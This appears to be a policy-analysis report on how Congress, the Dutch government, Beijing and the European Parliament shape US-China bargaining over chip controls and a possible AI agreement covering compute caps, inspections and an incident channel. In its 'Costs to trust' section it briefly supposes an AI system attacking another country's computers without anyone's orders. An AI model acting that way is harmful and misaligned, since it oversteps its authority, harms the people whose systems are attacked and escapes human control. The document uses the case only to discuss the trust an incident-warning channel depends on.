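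The most detailed public text, the U.S. House committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would require American officials to start talks with allied governments as soon as the law took effect. After 120 days they would report to Congress on progress and on any extra incentives the allies needed. By day 240 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted controls with "the same practical effect" as the American ones, or list those that had not. The Commerce Department would then impose American controls on machines from the listed countries. The commerce secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if three other cabinet members agreed and the ally was taking steps that Washington could verify.

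The Senate version gives allies less time: 150 days, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group that supports the bill. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) adds that officials could extend the period by up to 90 days. Both versions base the American claim to control foreign machines on the American parts and technology inside them. In the House text, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

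Passing the MATCH Act would strengthen the American threat to allies, whereas passing a ban on chip sales to China would end the ban's use as a threat. Until the MATCH Act passes, American diplomats can only say that Congress might act, but afterwards they could point to a date. They would also still have something to offer, because the House text lets officials lift the American controls for an ally that adopts its own. Officials would have to restore the controls if the ally later weakened its rules.

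But the Act gives an ally only a small reason to give in early. To avoid American controls, the Netherlands would have to adopt its own with the same practical effect, so ASML would lose much the same sales either way. By aligning, the Dutch government would keep the right to issue the licences itself and avoid American restrictions on the components that ASML needs, one of the methods suggested in the House text. Because it would lose heavily either way, it has more to gain from stopping the bill than from negotiating under it.

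The Dutch government tried to stop the proposed US restrictions on ASML's exports. On 23 June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* quotes him as calling it "exceptional" that he had come to put Dutch concerns to Congress. He had reason to come, since ASML had earned €27 billion in China over three years, between 26 and 36 per cent of its revenue, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The same article quotes his main argument, that export controls work best when countries cooperate "out of conviction".

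Lutnick had accused ASML the week before of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China, which ASML denied. Neither report says that Lutnick used the MATCH Act in the talks, for instance by offering to have it softened if the Dutch tightened their own rules. Sjoerdsma was responding to the text of the bill when he objected that it "seems to suggest" that the United States could impose measures on his country. A public bill can put pressure on an ally in this way even if no negotiator mentions it, so it is hard to tell whether the pressure came from the diplomats or only from Congress.

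The Dutch position hardened as the defence bill approached. On 18 November, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the government had formally rejected the Act, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the government had told POLITICO the Act's reach was unacceptable between partners. A week later, the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on preventing the Act from passing. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" before a summit with France on 2 December.

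The Dutch parliament then wrote directly to American lawmakers, warning that the Act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). In Putnam's terms, Level II actors in one country were lobbying their counterparts in another. The letter could also have helped Dutch ministers at Level I, by letting them tell Washington that parliament opposed controls imposed from abroad and that a government seen to be giving way might not get them through. However, the public statements concern who should decide on Dutch exports and do not name a set of controls that parliament would reject.

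Before December, only Congress clearly shifted its position. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the later one requires it to get American permission. Eastland calls this a small win for the toolmakers. She does not say whether Dutch lobbying produced it, and American toolmakers wanted softer terms too. None of the public Dutch statements includes an offer of tighter controls in return for dropping the bill. Japan's government does not appear in these exchanges, although Tokyo Electron faces the same limits.

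That record doesn't show that the threat has failed, because its deadline has not started to run. The Netherlands had already restricted some of ASML's sales to China after consulting Washington, and it might do so again once the alternative was an American rule with a deadline. But it might doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. Under the House text, American officials would judge whether an ally's controls have the same practical effect as American ones, and Trump's finding on TikTok showed how generously an administration can make such a judgement when it wants a deal. The administration has also licensed 880,000 chips itself, which would make it awkward to tell the Dutch that their sales to China were too dangerous.

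### Beijing's response

The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the three bills in July, when the Senate prepared to put them in its defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, acknowledged that the defence bill was a domestic American matter but rejected "negative content about China" in it. He warned that disrupting supply chains would serve nobody. He offered no concession to have the provisions removed, and he treated Congress and the administration as one government that ought to stop. A negotiator who said he could not control Congress would probably get little sympathy from such a counterpart.

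China objected more sharply to a rule the administration made itself. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from renting access to restricted chips abroad, one of the aims of the AI OVERWATCH Act. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the rule ran "counter to the common understandings between the two countries". The remark suggests Beijing thought Washington had agreed to hold back on new controls, or wanted others to think so. The administration could amend the rule in a later bargain, but it could not amend the same restriction in a statute.

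China has also prepared a legal reply to American controls that reach into other countries. On 7 April the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that allow countermeasures when a foreign state's unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction harms Chinese interests. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article on People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, presents the regulations alongside its criticism of the MATCH Act. The Act had reached the House only five days earlier, too short a gap to suggest that the regulations were written in response.

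The regulations permit countermeasures but do not require them, so Chinese negotiators cannot claim that the law forces them to retaliate. The rule on exporting TikTok's algorithm also leaves the choice to the government. The People's Daily Online article of 4 December does not mention China using the regulations in response to the chip bills. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML could be among the first companies affected, because it would need American permission to repair machines for Chinese customers, and Beijing could penalise it for obeying the Act.

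## Legislatures in negotiations over AI agreements

The chip bills limit what a president can offer Beijing. Congress could matter more in an agreement on how the two countries build and use AI, because some of the terms would require new American law. So far the United States and China have agreed only on things that no legislature has to approve.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate announcements, in which the White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear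 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

After the US and China agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and an incident channel, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately ruled out anything more ambitious. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

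The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had discussed the channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng, said they would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share methods of testing advanced systems.

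Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, VOA reported, so outsiders cannot tell what counts as a major operation. Biden and Xi made a narrower pledge in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the White House included in its published account of their meeting. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

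All of these are political commitments, and none needed a vote. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report important non-binding instruments to Congress, but legislators have no text to examine when an understanding is unwritten. Neither leader could have used a ratification requirement as leverage in these talks, because there was nothing to ratify. Either government can also abandon the commitments without anyone's approval.

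### What the Council of Europe's convention cost and won

One AI agreement does need ratification. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. It obliges governments to ensure that AI is developed and used in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin policy research institute GPPi, summarises Wade Hoxtell's study of the negotiations. According to the study, the United States and the European Commission dominated the discussions, although the United States took part as an observer.

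The delegations negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention disagreed mainly over whether it should cover private companies. The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Israel, wanted it to cover only public bodies. In 2023 the United States proposed letting each country choose whether to extend the rules beyond public bodies, and the European Union objected, according to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023). The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had always wanted companies included. By January 2024 the United States and several allies were threatening not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

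The final text requires governments to apply the convention to public bodies, but lets them address the risks from companies either by applying it to them or by taking other measures. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI governance* links this choice to American pressure. Governments also agreed to exempt national security. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negotiating within the Council of Europe affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private actors.

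Akin Gump described the American threat as one to withhold a signature, which is the executive's decision. The argument about legislators came from industry. The *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) from SIIA, an American trade association for software and information companies, objected that a binding European treaty would restrict elected officials who were still debating how to regulate AI, and pointed to more than 170 bills in state legislatures. American delegates may have made the same argument in private, but this is hard to establish because the governments excluded outside organisations from the final drafting group. The delegates hardly needed to invoke Congress, since the United States was clearly free to stay out of a European treaty.

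The United States signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in September 2024 but has not ratified it. In a policy brief, GPPi (2026) thought ratification highly unlikely under Trump. By the autumn of 2026, 21 parties had signed, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but only the European Union had ratified, according to the convention's entry in the Dutch Treaty Database. The Union ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council. The Union is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

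Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests why governments are slow to ratify the AI convention. A government gets credit for supporting the convention as soon as it signs, while ratifying can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new laws at home. Ratifying would also start the work of a conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and could gradually narrow what governments are free to do. The European Union could move first because it already had the AI Act to carry out the obligations.

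The countries that wanted the treaty to cover companies gave up a general rule doing so, partly to keep the United States in. Two years later, the United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it. GPPi thinks the compromises made the treaty weaker but easier for countries outside Europe to join, so the concession could still lead to American ratification under a later president. But next time, European negotiators have good reason to ask how the Senate would vote before making concessions for an American signature.

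### The votes in Washington after November 2026

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173, according to Lau and colleagues. The table shows how many Republican votes an AI agreement would need for approval if every member voted and every Democrat voted yes. It counts independents who sit with the Democrats as Democrats.

| Route | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
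|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 senators |
| Congressional-executive agreement, or a law, with the president's support | 60 senators to end debate, then a majority in each house | 4 senators |
| Law passed over the president's veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 senators and up to 31 representatives |
| Executive agreement or political commitment | None | None |

Democrats do not agree on what they want. On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI. They wanted a way to verify compliance, a task they compared to Soviet–American arms control, and asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that the senators also wanted domestic safeguards to proceed without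 waiting for a deal.

Those 17 senators could not block a treaty alone, since that takes 34 votes, but senators who reject an unverified pact could join others who reject any pact with China. The 17 did not threaten to vote against anything or say what kind of inspection would satisfy them. Some also have conflicting goals. Elizabeth Warren signed the letter and has also demanded that Congress set the rules on chip exports, so a pact that offered China chips in exchange for cooperation might lose votes among the senators who asked for a pact.

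Other members would go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the Act would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop companies from training advanced systems until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking or could disempower humanity. Individuals who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions were still in committee in the autumn. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of an AI law, although some Republicans had joined proposals to slow development (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

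Trump is harder to satisfy than either house of Congress. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 ruled out requiring companies to get a license before releasing new models. Congress cannot bypass him on a treaty, because only a president can negotiate one and send it to the Senate.

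In the Panama Canal talks, Carter wanted a treaty more than many senators did, so he could cite their reluctance when Panama asked for more. Trump is in the opposite position, because he wants binding rules on AI less than the senators who are about to take over the majority do. If Beijing proposed a binding limit and he said the Senate would never accept it, Chinese officials could quote the Van Hollen letter back to him. They would be more likely to believe him if he refused in his own name.

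Putnam's account of the Paris settlement with Vietnam suggests that the other side can gain when a leader's public wants an agreement more than the leader does. Some demand of this kind exists in the United States, where 64 per cent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll in September said AI was developing too fast. But the threat of losing office is weaker against a president who cannot run again, so a Chinese government that wanted a binding agreement would probably do better to wait for his successor.

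Negotiators would also have trouble finding out what the Senate would accept. In nuclear arms control, a few specialists such as Sam Nunn could speak for many undecided colleagues, but no senator yet has that standing on AI. Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports the committee. In the House, more than two dozen members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which could help with legislation, but the House does not vote on treaties.

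### Three terms Congress might be said to block

The most intrusive term of an AI agreement would be admitting foreign inspectors to private data centres. Without a new law, a president could show them the government's own computers, and companies could invite them in. Forcing an unwilling company to admit them would need a law and, because of the Constitution's limits on searches, usually a warrant. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit private factories. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26 but attached 28 conditions, including that inspectors need a warrant if an owner objects and may not send samples to laboratories outside the United States. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that he thinks would threaten national security.

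Beijing could read all of this, so it could easily confirm that Congress would have to act. It would have more reason to doubt a claim that the companies would never accept foreign inspectors, because the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September that provides for outside auditors. Chinese negotiators could ask why companies that accept auditors could not also accept inspectors. American negotiators could fairly answer that an auditor does not work for a rival government.

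A claim that the Senate would refuse foreign inspectors would probably win the United States no concessions, because the Chinese government has little wish to admit American inspectors either. It could accept the American excuse and offer its own, such as China's Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Both sides would then drop inspections, and the agreement would lose the verification that the 17 senators want. If senators insisted on inspectors in China while refusing them at home, the talks would probably end.

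An agreement under which each country inspects its own companies and shares the results may require much less from the Senate. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new ones. Under such an agreement, China and the United States would each have to decide whether to trust the other's auditors, which would be harder for the United States.

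A cap on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, would clearly need Congress's approval to bind every company. Presidents have no general power to forbid a company to train a model, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills without a law that allowed it. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but he did not limit the training itself. Here too, Beijing could check a president's claim to need Congress by reading American law.

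The House version of the superintelligence bill sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. That speed is realistic for the hardware AI companies were using in 2024. The Commerce Department licensed 880,000 chips for sale to China, so a cluster of 10,000 would be a small part of a national stock. Finding one that broke the rule would be difficult without access to data centres or reliable records of how companies use their chips. A negotiator who used Congress to rule out inspections would therefore make the cap much harder to enforce.

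Trump could not convincingly blame Congress for refusing a cap he himself opposes. A later president who wanted a cap could more usefully claim that Congress would pass one only if Americans could check large training runs in China. The Van Hollen letter would support this claim, as would the test-ban debates of 1963, when senators had genuine doubts about inspection.

Whether Beijing would make concessions for such a cap depends on how high it is. If the cap were higher than anything Chinese developers could reach for several years, it would restrain American companies first, and China might accept some verification in return. A low cap would stop both countries' developers at once, and American companies would have more chips to resume with if the agreement collapsed. Soviet planners faced a similar risk under the Baruch Plan.

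The superintelligence bill would also let the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year. This makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but it would weaken the president's bargaining position because his own appointee could raise the threshold. To make its limit credible abroad, Congress would have to keep that power for itself.

Relief from chip controls is different because the president can grant it himself until the defence bill becomes law. A ban in that bill would limit what he could offer, and Beijing could confirm the limit by reading the law. Whether the ban strengthened his bargaining position would depend on how much China wanted an AI agreement without the chips.

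The evidence on how Beijing would react is mixed. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200 chips, which suggests it might not miss them. According to The Straits Times, officials in Beijing attributed the latest curbs to divisions inside the administration, which gave them an incentive to protect their relationship with Trump. A president who looks friendlier than the people around him can more plausibly say that others are constraining him. But China's commerce ministry was also threatening countermeasures, and the two countries' trade truce had a deadline in January. A ban that could not be lifted could lead Beijing to give up on the AI dialogue as well as the chips.

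### The National People's Congress and the European Parliament

Formally, the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The full Congress has never rejected a bill that the leadership put before it. The Standing Committee has occasionally been less obedient. In April 1999 it fell one vote short of passing a change to the highway law to allow a fuel tax, though it passed the change six months later. But a treaty that Xi had signed would matter far more to the leadership than a fuel tax, and a foreign negotiator would have no reason to believe that the Standing Committee might defeat it.

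Even a legislature that will not reject a treaty can delay it. China signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, and its officials have said for years that the treaty is before the National People's Congress. The United States Senate rejected the same treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Most observers assume that China is waiting for the United States to ratify first, and the Congress gives China's leaders diplomatic cover for that decision, much as Iran's parliament does for its leadership. If Washington relied openly on Senate approval for an AI agreement, Beijing could delay its own ratification until the Senate had voted without losing anything by waiting.

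The European Parliament is a more believable constraint. Many of the European Union's international agreements need its consent, the Commission cannot order it to vote yes, and its votes are public. It has also refused consent and obtained better terms. In February 2010 it voted 378 to 196 to reject an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank-transfer data. American officials accepted a new version with more safeguards, including a Europol check on each American request, and the Parliament approved it that July. This is close to Humphreys's model, in which legislators turn down a deal because they expect a better one soon.

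The European Parliament has supported what European governments were doing on AI. It approved accession to the Council of Europe's convention, as reported in SUD.UA's *Europe Introduces Mandatory Rules for Public Authorities Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also voted 405 to 133 to call for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. A European negotiator could use that majority to resist a weak text, but a demanding parliament helps little when the other side is willing to leave the talks. In the Council of Europe negotiations, Europeans wanted wider coverage but had to concede because they also wanted the United States to sign.

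### Costs to trust

Trump's handling of the TikTok Act and the chip bills has already given Chinese officials reason to doubt that Congress can bind a president. If an American negotiator says the Senate would reject a term and then accepts it anyway, the loss of credibility could spread to trade talks and warnings about AI incidents, because the same few people handle both.

The incident channel depends more than a trade deal does on each side believing the other. Suppose an American AI system attacked Chinese computers without anyone's orders, and Bessent told He Lifeng so. No inspector could confirm it within hours, so He Lifeng would have to judge the message partly by whether Bessent had told the truth before. Bluffing about Congress to win a few points would not be worth having a later warning ignored.

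AI agreements could be especially vulnerable to failing after signature. An inspection treaty might need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and then a law that both houses pass. If each step independently had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of both succeeding would be 64 per cent, and Beijing would discount American promises accordingly. Delay can also do harm. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law required for inspections of private plants. Inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000, three years after inspections began in other countries. AI companies could train several generations of models in that time, so a cap that was reasonable at signature might be far too low or too high when it took effect.

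Senators can also reopen terms without defeating a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations, so the Senate attached its changes as conditions on American consent. A similar condition on an AI treaty might bar model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and records of training runs from leaving the United States. This would be sensible protection against theft, but it could make a Chinese complaint about an American company impossible to investigate, and China could then adopt the same condition.

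Governments can sometimes reopen a text without damaging trust. In May 1988, Senate leaders postponed debate on the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles until Soviet and American officials had clarified what inspectors could examine. The two foreign ministers settled the points within days, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The senators wanted clarity on terms both governments had already accepted, so the Soviet side lost little by providing it.

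A rival can also respond with constraints of its own, which need not come from a legislature. A Chinese leader who had persuaded the military to accept American conditions could be as unwilling to ask it to accept more as Khrushchev was to go back to his ministers. China's ministries can also create constraints by writing new rules, as they did when the United States first tried to force the sale of TikTok, and they can do so much faster than Congress can pass a law.

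### Making a limit believable without bluffing

Negotiators can bring legislators into the talks. The American delegation to the 1945 conference that wrote the United Nations Charter included Senators Connally and Vandenberg, and the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. In 1985, after three Soviet–American agreements of the 1970s had gone unratified, the Senate's party leaders, Robert Dole and Robert Byrd, created the Arms Control Observer Group for the new nuclear talks in Geneva. Its members, who came from both parties, received briefings from the American negotiators and met Soviet ones, but did not negotiate themselves.

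The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was the Senate Arms Control Observer Group's first major success, though Ronald Reagan's reputation as an opponent of the Soviet Union would have helped any treaty he signed. The group could both strengthen and weaken American leverage. Soviet diplomats could hear directly from senators that a term would fail, but they could also learn which senators were flexible. Senators who spend years following a negotiation may also come to want the treaty, which makes them better advocates for it at home but makes the other side less worried that they will reject it.

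An AI observer group would need several Republicans, because a treaty needs at least 11 Republican votes, and members trusted by colleagues who do not follow the technology. The Senate could create the group without the president, but he could exclude it from the negotiations. Under Trump it may have little to observe except the dialogue and the incident channel, but senators who learned about those now would be better informed when a president did want a treaty.

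Congress could also vote on its conditions before the talks, as the Senate did before the Kyoto climate conference. In July 1997 it resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that bound rich countries unless the treaty also set commitments for developing countries over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, exempted developing countries anyway. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. The resolution was public and precise enough to leave foreign governments in no doubt about the Senate's condition for ratification, but it did not persuade developing countries to accept commitments.

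A resolution on AI might do better if it named terms that China could accept. The sponsors of the Senate resolution of May 1963 supported a test ban that Moscow was willing to sign. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to end debate on a resolution supporting, for instance, a compute cap with exchanges of audit results. The resolution would not bind the president, but he and Beijing would learn from it what could pass. Beijing would also learn how little it needed to offer, unless the conditions were close to what the senators really required.

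Public vote counts are easier to arrange than either remedy, but a count helps a foreign government only if it concerns a particular term. The letter to Iran in 2015 had 47 Republican signatures but did not specify any terms. An American negotiator would learn more by asking senators to say publicly whether they would vote for a treaty with inspectors in American data centres, and whether they would vote for one without. Some would exaggerate, and others would change their minds, as Jon Kyl did over New START. But Chinese officials could follow the answers in the press, and American negotiators would know they could be caught misreporting them.
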